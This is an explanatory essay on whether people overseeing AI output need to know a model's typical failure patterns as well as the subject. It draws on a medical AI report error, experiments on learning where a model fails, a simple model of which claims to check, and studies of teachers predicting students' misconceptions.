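# Does overseeing AI errors require expertise beyond mastery of the subject?

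## What an overseer of AI might need to know

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people check what an AI system produces and correct it, reject it or stop the system when something is wrong. Organisations mostly choose these people for their knowledge of the subject, so doctors read AI-written medical reports and programmers review AI-written code. It is an open question whether that knowledge is enough, because a person can know a subject thoroughly without knowing where a particular AI model tends to make mistakes in it.

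In May 2024, Google published *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (Yang, Xu, Sellergren and colleagues, 2024), a paper on its Med-Gemini family of medical AI models. One figure shows a report that the model wrote from an abnormal CT scan of a head, with a caption describing the report as correct. The report lists an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood, but there is no body part called the basilar ganglia. The model combined the names of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to control movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. None of them caught the error, which was noticed by Bryan Moore, a neurologist with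 expertise in AI. Google called it a typo and quietly corrected its blog post, then restored the original wording with a note that "basilar" is a common mistranscription of "basal" that the model had picked up from its training data.

This case does not prove that doctors need special training in AI errors. Any physician could have recognised the error on inspection, so the reviewers probably didn't lack knowledge of anatomy. It is unclear what they did lack, and Google gave no direct answer when The Verge asked how the mistake had been missed. Perhaps they read for the finding, which Google maintains was real, and paid little attention to the wording. Moore, who caught the error, knew both neurology and AI, so we can't tell which of the two mattered.

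### Overseers, annotators and red-teamers

An overseer, broadly, is anyone who judges AI output and can accept, correct or reject it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as the deliberate work of monitoring and intervening, often shared among several people. A radiologist may correct individual AI reports as they come in, while a system designer watches for a slow decline in the model's performance over many cases.

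Annotators are overseers whose ratings, labels or corrections developers use to train or evaluate a model. Much of their work is for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they usually compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the original model until its answers score highly with the reward model. Missed errors are therefore more serious here than when a radiologist lets a single bad report through, because annotators who keep overlooking the same kind of error train the model to make it.

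Red-teamers try to make a model fail so that its developers can fix the failure before it hurts someone. They have to find errors that nobody has pointed out to them, so their work is a fairly direct test of whether people can learn where a model is weak.

Oversight gets harder once the model is better at the task than the person checking it. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), ordinary supervision breaks down because an AI agent (a system that carries out a chain of actions on its own) may act faster than anyone can review or may work outside the reviewer's expertise. Scalable oversight methods help people supervise models on tasks they could not judge well unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer questions with the help of an AI assistant that could be wrong. In another method, debate, two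 AI systems argue for and against a claim and a human judge weighs the arguments. These methods are still mostly at the research stage, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action of an agent that works through long chains of steps, and should instead make decisions at chosen points. It would help whoever chooses those points to know where the agent usually makes mistakes.

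### Three things an overseer can know

Domain mastery is enough skill in the subject of an AI's output to tell right from wrong by inspecting it. For example, a radiologist with domain mastery who is checking an AI-written report on a head CT scan can see from the scan whether the basal ganglia contain an old infarct, and knows that no anatomical structure is called the "basilar ganglia".

Failure-pattern knowledge is knowing which inputs a particular model tends to get wrong, and how. The Med-Gemini paper contains a fair amount of it. A radiologist graded the model's reports against the original human ones for 92 head and neck scans and recorded the reason for each grade. The worst reports would have led to the wrong treatment where the original led to the right one. Yang and colleagues found that about half of these had missed something on the scan, and the other half had invented something,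 such as a cyst or a subdural haematoma (a bleed under the brain's outer covering). In milder errors, the model often misjudged or understated changes in the brain's white matter. The model also worked from only one series of images per patient, so an overseer who knew this would know to check the others.

Such patterns may not carry over even between closely related models. The head CT model's reports would have led to correct treatment for 57% of abnormal scans and 45% of normal ones, while Google's chest X-ray model did better on normal images. The gap in the CT results could easily be chance, since there were only 27 normal head scans and one grader. If the gap is real, a radiologist who had learned from the X-ray model to check reports on normal images less carefully would be less careful where the CT model makes more errors.

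Whether a model makes an error can depend on what the question includes. Judy Gichoya, a radiology professor at Emory University, showed a later Google model, MedGemma, the same rib X-ray twice. When the question included details such as the patient's age and gender, the model identified the problem. When she asked only what was in the X-ray, the model described a normal chest. An overseer who knew this would read the prompt as well as the answer.

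General AI literacy is knowing broadly how AI models work and that they can err, without knowing where a given model errs. Gichoya also gave an example of this, telling The Verge that such models tend to make things up and do not admit when they don't know something. That is a good reason to be careful, but a radiologist who knows only this has no idea which sentence in a pile of reports to check first.

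Education researchers have long distinguished between knowing a subject and knowing how others get it wrong. Knowledge of students' typical mistakes is part of what they call pedagogical content knowledge (PCK).

### Three positions

The simplest position is that mastery of the subject is enough. On this view, a specialist who actually looks will see an error whatever its source, and errors get through because of haste, boredom or misplaced trust. The "basilar ganglia" episode fits this view quite well. The remedy would be more time and better working conditions, and teaching specialists about the model would be a distraction.

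Another view is that knowing how an AI tends to fail helps an overseer beyond what mastery of the subject provides. Specialists cannot check everything with equal care, and they learned where to expect errors from the mistakes of human colleagues. Two recent studies make this view plausible but don't establish it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) graded notebooks that people produced with AI agents and measured how well those people understood the results. Experts in the subject averaged 51% on understanding, more than twice the novices' score, but with a standard deviation of 44 points. Expertise raised the highest scores but not the lowest, so some experts understood very little of what they had made. The study does not show that this was because they lacked knowledge of the AI's failures.

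The other study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), followed 36 participants overseeing agents that write code. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, though their success at detecting defects varied a lot. Knowing more about how the model tends to behave might have led them to the missing evidence, but so might knowing more about programming.

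The most ambitious position is that knowing what AI errors look like can partly replace mastery of the subject, so that a person who could not do the task might still catch a useful share of the errors. As a small example, Bowman and colleagues warned their participants that the assistant was very unlikely to contradict itself, so one early mistake would shape its later answers, and advised resetting it several times during a conversation. A participant can follow that advice without knowing the subject, and if the answer changes after a reset, at least one version is wrong.

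Some of these positions are compatible. Knowledge of AI failure patterns might help both specialists and laypeople. Or it might help laypeople a good deal and specialists not at all, in which case mastery would be enough, but knowledge of failure patterns could still partly replace it. The only two claims that contradict each other are that mastery is enough and that knowledge of failure patterns adds to it.

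### Domain experts, oversight experts and the conditions for doing the job

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) distinguish domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from "oversight experts", who are trained to detect AI failures. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction in a radiology example, where a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while clinical safety officers monitor the AI tool for drift. They add that oversight increasingly calls for "understanding model behaviour and error modes", which is the considered judgement of a large group of specialists rather than a measurement. Splitting the job between two people also leaves open how much either would gain from the other's knowledge.

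Domain experts themselves seem to want to understand the AI they oversee. In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers in 20 minutes, which left under 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. One approach they liked better was to look for undeserved points by working out the AI's strengths and weaknesses. However, the workshops were about designing interfaces, and participants' preference for an approach is weak evidence that it catches more errors.

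Knowledge is only part of what an overseer needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The first is causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not provide. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which a sleep-deprived or hopelessly bored person may lack. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. On this account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

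Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of four conditions, treating it as something that makes the conditions easier to meet. They list domain expertise and overseer training as separate aids. Expertise supports epistemic access and sometimes causal power, while training can in principle support all four conditions. Such training includes showing overseers a system's errors in advance so that they recognise them later, which is close to teaching failure patterns.

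The dispute over mastery therefore falls mainly under epistemic access, but when an expert misses an error, the other conditions could also explain why. Self-control is the most troublesome of these because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the American hospital group Providence, gave The Verge an example. An AI tool turns a doctor's shorthand for a daily aspirin into plain instructions for the patient, and does it correctly so many times that the doctor stops reading them. When the tool then misreads the abbreviation, the doctor misses the error, and knowing more pharmacology would not have helped. The conditions may also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the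 situation than those who had one.

### What a decisive experiment would look like

To separate these explanations, researchers could run a two-by-two experiment that varies domain mastery and knowledge of the model's failure patterns independently. They would recruit radiologists and doctors from other specialties, and teach a random half of each group how the model tends to fail. Everyone would then check the same reports, some of which contain errors the researchers planted so that they can count who catches them. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the result.

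| Share of errors caught | Not taught the model's failure patterns | Taught the model's failure patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 70% | 85% |
| Doctors from other specialties | 20% | 40% |

Teaching radiologists the failure patterns raises their figure by 15 points, from 70 to 85, so this knowledge helps even those who have mastered the subject. The same lesson raises the other doctors' figure by 20 points, from 20 to 40. Without the lesson, radiologists are 50 points ahead of the other doctors, so for those doctors the lesson makes up for 20/50, or 40%, of what mastery provides on this task.

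The catch rate alone can mislead. Suppose the lesson is that the model invents subdural haematomas. A doctor who cannot read the scan could catch every invented one by striking out all haematomas, including the real ones. The experiment therefore has to include correct reports and count both overreliance (accepting wrong AI output) and underreliance (rejecting correct output). It should also include kinds of errors the lesson did not cover, in case people who look for haematomas stop looking for anything else.

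General AI literacy needs a separate control, because people who are taught a model's failure patterns also learn that it fails, and knowing that alone may make them read more carefully. The untaught groups should get a warning that the model fails, without the details, and the same amount of time. Mastery is harder to control for because researchers cannot randomly assign people to ten years of radiology, and specialists differ from other people in age, confidence and much else. Testing the same people on topics inside and outside their specialty would partly solve this.

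Few studies come close to this design, and many do not record enough to reconstruct it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments on whether explanations help people use AI, recommends reporting participants' expertise in the domain, in AI and in data analysis separately. Most of the studies it covers omit some of this, and most measure knowledge only by asking participants to rate their own. A high self-rating for AI is at best a sign of general AI literacy. Less complete designs can still answer part of the question. An experiment with only specialists can show whether teaching failure patterns adds to mastery. If the participants are all laypeople, an experiment can show that the teaching helps them, but measuring how much mastery it replaces requires a comparison with untaught specialists.

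## The arguments for and against, and a simple model

An overseer who knows where a model tends to fail can look there first. This helps only if the model's errors follow a pattern that people can learn and the overseer lacks the time or attention to check everything carefully.

### The error boundary

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied what makes such a pattern learnable. They call the division between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. Suppose a model predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital, and is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and right about everyone else. A doctor who knows this boundary can ignore the model for those patients and rely on it for the rest.

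The researchers used a game to test people's ability to learn an AI's error boundaries. They hired 25 workers per condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether they were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. The worker could accept Marvin's advice or press a "compute" button that gave the right answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile on average only if Marvin's chance of being wrong was below 20%. The game generated the rule for defects at random, so knowing the subject didn't help, and workers could score well only by learning where Marvin failed.

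In one worker's case, Marvin failed on every small circle. After an early loss, the worker began to override it on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. The worker then learned that Marvin also failed on the blue ones, made another mistake on a red one, and finally worked out that colour didn't matter. The worker made most of the wrong decisions before round 45.

Simple boundaries were easier to learn. Workers scored higher when one combination of features covered all of Marvin's errors (such as red squares) than when it took two combinations to cover them (such as red squares and small circles). Scores also generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, probably because workers had more possible explanations to rule out.

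The consistency of Marvin's errors also affected how well workers learned when to trust it. In the basic game, Marvin was always wrong inside the boundary and never wrong outside it. When it was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects inside, workers found this harder to learn but still improved with practice. When it was wrong on 85% of objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside, the share of workers choosing correctly stayed near 50% throughout. An error outside the boundary looks like evidence against the right rule, so a worker who has found the rule may drop it. Some workers may also have understood the pattern but preferred to be safe, because accepting Marvin's advice outside this noisy boundary earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

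The results probably overstate people's ability to learn, because Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam. The "compute" button also gave workers the right answer, whereas a doctor who distrusts a model's prediction has to make a better one, which normally takes domain mastery. So the game shows that people without mastery can learn a failure pattern and benefit from it if something else supplies the right answers, but it can't show whether knowing the pattern would help an expert.

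Real models may be closer to the noisy version of Marvin. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues divided the errors of several models from summer 2025 into a systematic part, where a model is wrong in the same way on every attempt, and a random part, where its answers vary from one attempt to the next. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random part became. An overseer could still learn which kinds of task make a model erratic, but that knowledge would be less useful for judging any single output.

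Learning an AI's failure patterns is also slower for some kinds of work. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats the user's problem as learning where an AI is reliable. (Gans calls this "mastery", but it is failure-pattern knowledge, not domain mastery.) In Gans's mathematical model, people can learn this quickly for a narrow job with fixed templates, but slowly for open-ended work, where the AI's success on one task does little to predict its success on the next. A radiologist who reads the same type of AI report every day should therefore have a better chance of learning the pattern than someone who uses a chatbot for everything.

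### A model of checking

A small model illustrates how domain mastery and knowledge of failure patterns could work together. Its numbers do not come from any study.

Suppose an AI's output contains *n* claims and the overseer has time to check *k* of them. Claim *i* is wrong with probability *pᵢ*. If the overseer checks a wrong claim, they recognise the error with probability *r*. Then:

expected catches = *r* × (the sum of *pᵢ* over the claims checked)

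Domain mastery raises *r*. Failure-pattern knowledge leaves *r* alone and improves the choice of claims to check.

Suppose a report has 20 claims, five of which are citations. Each citation has a 0.28 chance of being wrong and each of the other 15 claims has a 0.04 chance, so the report contains on average 5 × 0.28 + 15 × 0.04 = 2 errors. An expert recognises 90% of the errors they look at, and a novice recognises 50%. There is time to check five claims, except in the last row of the table.

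| Who checks what | Expected errors among the claims checked | Chance of recognising each | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, five difficult claims that are not citations | 0.2 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Novice, five claims at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Expert, five claims at random | 0.5 | 0.9 | 22.5% |
| Novice, the five citations | 1.4 | 0.5 | 35% |
| Expert, the five citations | 1.4 | 0.9 | 63% |
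| Expert, all 20 claims | 2.0 | 0.9 | 90% |

A novice who knows about the citations catches more errors than an expert who checks at random. But the same knowledge helps the expert more, adding 40.5 percentage points compared with 22.5 for the novice. The formula multiplies the two kinds of knowledge, so knowing where to look is more useful to someone who can recognise an error.

Knowing the pattern of errors helps more when the errors are less evenly spread. If all 20 claims had the same 0.1 chance of being wrong, it wouldn't matter which five the overseer checked, and only mastery would matter. Real gains from targeting can be small. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a method that learns where AI predictions most need human correction and sends more human checks there. Compared with spreading the checks evenly, it needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels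 for the same accuracy on synthetic data, but only 4.5% fewer on a real survey with 68 tasks. The method was meant to estimate averages well rather than catch individual errors. Still, a 4.5% reduction is much smaller than the gain in the table, where targeting nearly triples the number of errors the expert catches.

Knowing the pattern of errors also helps less as models improve. If every error probability in the example halved, the percentages would stay the same, but an expert who knew the pattern would catch only about 0.4 more errors per report than one who didn't, down from about 0.8. Gans reaches a similar result with a different argument, finding that the benefit of knowing where an AI is unreliable shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable relative to the stakes.

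The model's single *r* is a simplification. Almost anyone can find out whether a cited court case exists, but it may take a lawyer to see that the case doesn't support the argument. A novice's *r* might therefore be close to an expert's for invented citations but near zero for misused ones. Mastery may also save time. An expert who worked twice as fast could check ten claims at random and catch 45% of the errors, more than the novice who checks only the citations.

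*A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a searcher looks for an object hidden in one of several boxes, each of which takes a known time to search. If a search never misses the object, the quickest method on average is to start with the box that has the highest probability of containing the object per minute of searching. In the report above, a citation is seven times as likely to be wrong as any other claim, so citations should come first unless they take more than seven times as long to check.

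In most models of oversight, the two kinds of knowledge are harder to tell apart. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives each worker a single "verification reliability", which determines how likely a given amount of checking is to reveal an AI's error. A worker could score highly on it by knowing the subject or by knowing where to look. Unlike the table, the model lets workers decide whether checking is worth the effort. A slightly less reliable checker may rationally stop checking and accept whatever the AI produces. Teaching people failure patterns might therefore lead some of them to start checking, although the paper also finds that better checkers sometimes hand too much work to the AI.

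### Whether experts can work out the errors themselves

People who think mastery is enough can object that no expert checks claims at random. A lawyer already knows that citations are easy to get wrong, and may check them first without any training in AI. Teachers can predict some of their students' likely mistakes by reasoning about the subject, and perhaps experts can predict a model's mistakes in the same way.

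In the example, they wouldn't have to do it perfectly. An expert who checks five claims catches 9% of the errors if none of them is a citation, and each citation among the five adds 10.8 percentage points. Two citations are enough to beat checking at random, and three are enough to beat the novice who checks all five.

Some errors, such as physically impossible results, also stand out to an expert who knows nothing about the AI that made them. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who caught which errors when a person worked with a team of AI agents on three X-ray experiments. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. In two of the experiments, the person caught errors in others' work that made up 18% of all corrections, about the same share as the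 lead agent. In the third, the person's share was 8% and the lead agent's was 25%.

The reply is that an expert's sense of what is likely to go wrong comes from human mistakes, and models make different ones. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) says that leading AI models perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. An expert who expects a model to struggle where a person would might spend all five checks on the difficult claims. In the example, that catches 9% of the errors, which is worse than choosing claims at random.

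There is some evidence that people misjudge models in this way. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing a model get one question right or wrong and then judging whether it would get another right. People made these judgements in consistent ways, but the models' performance didn't always match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the study was about when people would use a model, not how well a specialist would choose which claims in a finished report to check.

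An AI's pattern of errors can also be unlike a human's and still be easy to learn. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

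Anthis and colleagues explain this by distinguishing whether a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what people expect from how clearly people can see them. A calculator is nothing like a person, but everyone knows what it can do. If that is right, experts need a model's mistakes to be regular enough to notice, but not necessarily human-like. The same regularity made Marvin's boundary learnable. However, the experiment measured willingness to use a tool, and participants didn't have to find an error in a diagram.

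So the objection holds only for models whose errors fall where the subject is hard. An expert can't tell whether a given model is one of these just by thinking about the subject.

### Checking everything

Another objection is that overseers should check every claim instead of choosing which ones to check. In the example, an expert who checks all 20 claims catches 90% of the errors, and knowing about the citations adds nothing. For a short output with high stakes, this is a good reason to pay for reviewers' time before paying for lessons about the model.

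For most other work there isn't enough time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a company's capacity to review code doesn't grow just because its AI agents can write more of it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) says that more accurate models can make checking more expensive, because human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. In the model, *r* may fall as the AI improves, so the 90% in the table is probably too high for an AI that is nearly always right.

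An overseer who is short of time could still skim everything. Suppose the expert reads all 20 claims in the time it takes to check five properly. Checking the five citations catches 63% of the errors, so skimming is better only if the expert can recognise more than 63% of errors at that speed. That may be unrealistic even when all the information is on the screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who could see a list of an AI agent's steps still missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

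Time spent checking matters even without a fixed limit, because it could be spent on something else. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who searches an AI's draft for an error with no idea where it might be. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and an error that gets through leads to 600 minutes of lost time later. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that level, a worker who spends the best amount of time on checking lets an error through in 0.85% of drafts, however good the AI is. A better AI therefore saves the worker checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

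Lijo doesn't consider failure patterns, but they are easy to add. If knowing where to look halved the average time to find an error, the share of drafts that go out with an error would also halve, to about 0.42%. Knowing failure patterns would then help even people who could check everything, because it makes thorough checking faster.

Other AI models could do the full check instead, but in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined findings of several AI reviewers matched only 56.7% of the planted errors. Newer models may well do better. For now, someone who hands over the full check still needs to know which errors AI reviewers tend to miss.

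Full checking also covers only what is on the page. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, points out that a lawyer can check a fabricated citation against the record, but nothing in a document reveals that it leaves out an important ruling. According to the paper, the only way to find such an omission is to redo the work. This seems too strong, because some omissions follow a pattern. In the paper's own example, a New York judge found that AI-written filings often ignore binding decisions of the Appellate Division, one of the state's appeal courts. A lawyer who knows this can search that court's decisions without redoing everything else.

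### When a known pattern draws attention from other errors

Knowing what to look for could make people worse at seeing anything else. The best-known evidence is an experiment described in *Visual Illusions in Radiology*, in which 24 radiologists looked for small nodules in lung scans. The researchers put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a typical nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it, and most of those had looked straight at it. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such studies, radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image can also become less likely to notice others.

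Nobody had taught these radiologists how an AI fails. They were searching for nodules, a medical target, so domain mastery can also narrow attention. Training can widen it too. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists learn to look for findings unrelated to the reason for the scan, and may have search strategies for doing so. A lesson on a model's failures could likewise teach people to check a second time for other errors.

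The checking model suggests when the narrowing would do real harm. Suppose that knowing about the citations makes the expert less alert elsewhere, so that they recognise only half of the errors in the other claims. With time to check all 20 claims, they catch 78% of the errors, compared with 90% without the lesson. With time for ten, they check the citations and five other claims and catch 68%, compared with 45% for a fully alert expert who checks ten claims at random. The danger is greatest for people who have time to check nearly everything, who also gain least from knowing the pattern.

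Knowledge of an AI's error patterns also goes out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier experiments, in which an update made an AI more accurate overall but people working with it did worse, because the new version failed where they had learned to trust it. In the worked example, suppose an update fixes the citations but makes five of the figures unreliable, with the same probabilities as before. An expert who keeps checking the citations would then catch 9% of the errors.

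Overseers can guard against changes in the pattern of errors by keeping some of their checks for places where they expect none. If the expert skips one of the five citations to check another claim chosen at random, the expected catch falls from 63% to about 52%. That is a large drop for a single report, but over many reports the random checks would reveal a change in the pattern. Gans describes a similar problem for users, who avoid the tasks an AI used to get wrong and so never discover that it has improved. For an overseer, the greater danger is that the AI has become worse at something nobody checks any more.

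## What teachers know about their students' mistakes

Few studies of AI oversight measure both what people know about a subject and what they know about the errors likely to come up in it. Education researchers have tested teachers on both kinds of knowledge and compared how much their students learned. A chemistry teacher, for example, has to know chemistry, and also sees each new class make mistakes, often the same ones as the previous class.

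Lee Shulman, an American educational psychologist, introduced pedagogical content knowledge (PCK) in papers published in 1986 and 1987. *Pedagogical Content Knowledge and Content Knowledge of Secondary Mathematics Teachers* (Krauss, Brunner and colleagues, 2008) summarises the 1986 definition, in which PCK includes knowing how to present a subject so that other people understand it and knowing what students tend to believe about it, including their misconceptions. Only the part about misconceptions resembles failure-pattern knowledge. Shulman also set a high standard for subject knowledge, expecting a good teacher to understand why something is true as well as that it is true.

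Ball, Thames and Phelps (2008) write in *Content Knowledge for Teaching* that the idea caught on while it still needed clearer definitions and empirical testing. Many studies used teachers' degrees, courses or grades as a stand-in for their knowledge instead of testing it.

### The expert blind spot

Knowing a subject very well might even make it harder to see where others will go wrong. Nathan and Petrosino (2003) called this the "expert blind spot", in which teachers plan lessons around their own understanding and overlook what their students find difficult.

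*Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) had already described some evidence for it. In one study, 105 teachers ranked arithmetic and algebra problems by how hard their students would find them. The problems were stories, calculations described in words, or equations. Ninth-grade students who had finished a year of algebra solved more than half of the problems in words but fewer than 30% of the equations.

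The 39 high-school teachers expected the opposite, reasoning that an equation was already "pure math", while a story had to be translated into an equation first. The 30 middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics after leaving school, thought students would find their own ways to solve problems in words. Their ranking agreed well with the students' results (the rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was zero for the high-school teachers.

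These correlations are imprecise because they compare only six categories of problem. The two groups of teachers also differed in the ages of their students, not only in their mathematical background. The result fits the blind spot, but it doesn't show that studying more mathematics makes people worse at predicting difficulty.

Mastering a subject may make it harder to predict students' mistakes, because the steps of a familiar task become automatic with practice. Experts describing how they did such a task remember fewer of its steps than novices do, and someone who no longer notices a step is unlikely to expect others to get stuck on it. Nathan and colleagues blame something similar for the failure of "New Math", an American reform that began in the 1950s and rebuilt school mathematics around set theory and number theory. In their view, the mathematicians who designed it assumed that students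 would understand the subject once they saw its logical structure.

A comparison of six English teachers comes closer to separating the two kinds of knowledge. All six knew literature well, but only three had trained as teachers. When they planned readings for an imaginary ninth-grade class, the trained teachers chose 78% from books written for teenagers, while the untrained ones chose 72% from the literary canon. The untrained teachers had apparently not learned much about fourteen-year-olds from knowing literature. But the sample is tiny, and choosing suitable books isn't the same as predicting mistakes.

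### Predicting the wrong answer

Sadler and Sonnert (2016), in *Understanding Misconceptions*, describe a much larger study they published with colleagues in 2013. It covered 181 American middle-school science teachers and their 9,556 students. Everyone answered the same 20 multiple-choice questions on basic physics and chemistry, the students at the beginning, middle and end of the school year. For each question, the teachers also marked the wrong answer they thought students would choose most often.

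In one question, students had to say what happened to the wax of a candle that had burned away. Only 17% chose the correct answer, that it turned into invisible gases. Another 59% thought all the wax had melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder, which made up 71% of the wrong answers. The researchers counted a question as having a strong misconception if at least half of the wrong answers were the same, and 12 of the 20 questions qualified. Wrong answers to the other eight were more scattered. For example, when mercury was heated until it became a gas, the students who didn't realise it was still mercury were split between thinking it had become carbon dioxide, steam or air, or had been destroyed.

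On the 12 questions with a strong misconception, teachers gave the right answer 82.5% of the time but identified the students' most common wrong answer only 42.7% of the time. Some of those identifications were probably lucky guesses. Both sample questions have five options, so a teacher who knew the right answer and guessed among the other four would pick the most common wrong answer 25% of the time.

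The table shows how much classes improved over the year, in standard deviations of the students' first test scores.

| What the teacher knew | Gain on the 12 questions with a strong misconception | Gain on the other eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not the right answer | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| The right answer, but not the favourite wrong one | 0.40 | 0.77 (no strong misconception to know) |
| Both | 0.56 | – |

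On the eight questions without a strong misconception, students gained more than twice as much if their teacher knew the right answer. On questions with a strong misconception, students whose teacher knew only the right answer gained barely more than those whose teacher didn't know it. They gained more when the teacher also knew the most common wrong answer. Subject knowledge seems to have been enough when students didn't know something, but not when most of those who were wrong believed the same wrong thing.

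This doesn't hold for every student. The researchers added four reading and mathematics questions to the test, and the 27% of students who got fewer than half of them right made no significant progress on the questions with strong misconceptions, whatever their teacher knew. These students may have struggled to read the questions or may not have been trying.

Teachers knew the students' favourite wrong answer without knowing the right one in only 2% of responses. Sadler and Sonnert conclude that teachers need subject knowledge before they can know students' misconceptions. But the test partly guarantees the low figure, because most teachers who got a question wrong chose the students' favourite wrong answer. A teacher who believes that all the wax drips to the bottom of the holder can't also name this as a mistake. The researchers grouped the 2% with the teachers who knew neither answer,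 so their results can't show whether the most ambitious claim about failure-pattern knowledge is true, that knowing the typical mistakes could make up for not knowing the subject.

The teachers who shared their students' misconceptions point to a risk for overseers. An overseer whose own misconception matches a model's error will probably accept the error and feel sure that it is correct.

### Better knowledge or better teachers

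The study is correlational because the researchers only measured what teachers already knew. Teachers who can predict their students' mistakes may also plan better lessons or listen more carefully, and their students might have learned just as much if the teachers couldn't predict the mistakes. The teachers were also volunteers, and only about a third of those who signed up continued with the study, so those who did may have been unusually confident or keen.

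The researchers checked whether experience could explain the result. Once they accounted for the two kinds of knowledge, neither years of teaching nor years of teaching physical science made a statistically significant difference.

A teacher's knowledge of one topic also had little to do with how much students learned about another. A teacher might understand electrical circuits and the usual misconceptions about them, for example, and still teach chemical reactions badly. This makes general teaching ability a less likely explanation, because if some teachers were better at everything, their students should have gained on both topics.

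It's harder to rule out causes that are specific to a topic. A teacher who spends three weeks on burning might find out what students believe about candles, and the students might learn more about candles because of the time spent on the topic. To separate the two, researchers would have to tell a random half of the teachers which misconceptions students have, then compare their classes with the other teachers' classes.

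### The same test in biology

*The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge* (Chen et al., 2020) used the same method with 78 high-school biology teachers, 2,749 students and 29 questions. It measured the strength of each misconception as the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong choice, instead of only sorting misconceptions into strong and weak. On a question about the nucleus of a cell, most students knew that it contains DNA, but a little over half of those who were wrong thought it sits in the centre of the cell.

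When a misconception was weak, with about 40% of wrong answers being the most common one, the teacher's ability to predict it made no measurable difference. On these questions, students whose teacher knew the right answer were about 8 percentage points more likely to answer correctly at the end of the year than students whose teacher didn't. Prediction mattered more as misconceptions got stronger. For the strongest, students whose teacher knew both the right answer and the most common wrong one were 10 points ahead of those whose teacher knew only the right answer, and 20 points ahead of those whose teacher knew neither. These figures are adjusted for students' performance at the start of the year.

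This matches the simple model of checking an AI's report, in which knowing the pattern of errors helped only if the errors were concentrated somewhere.

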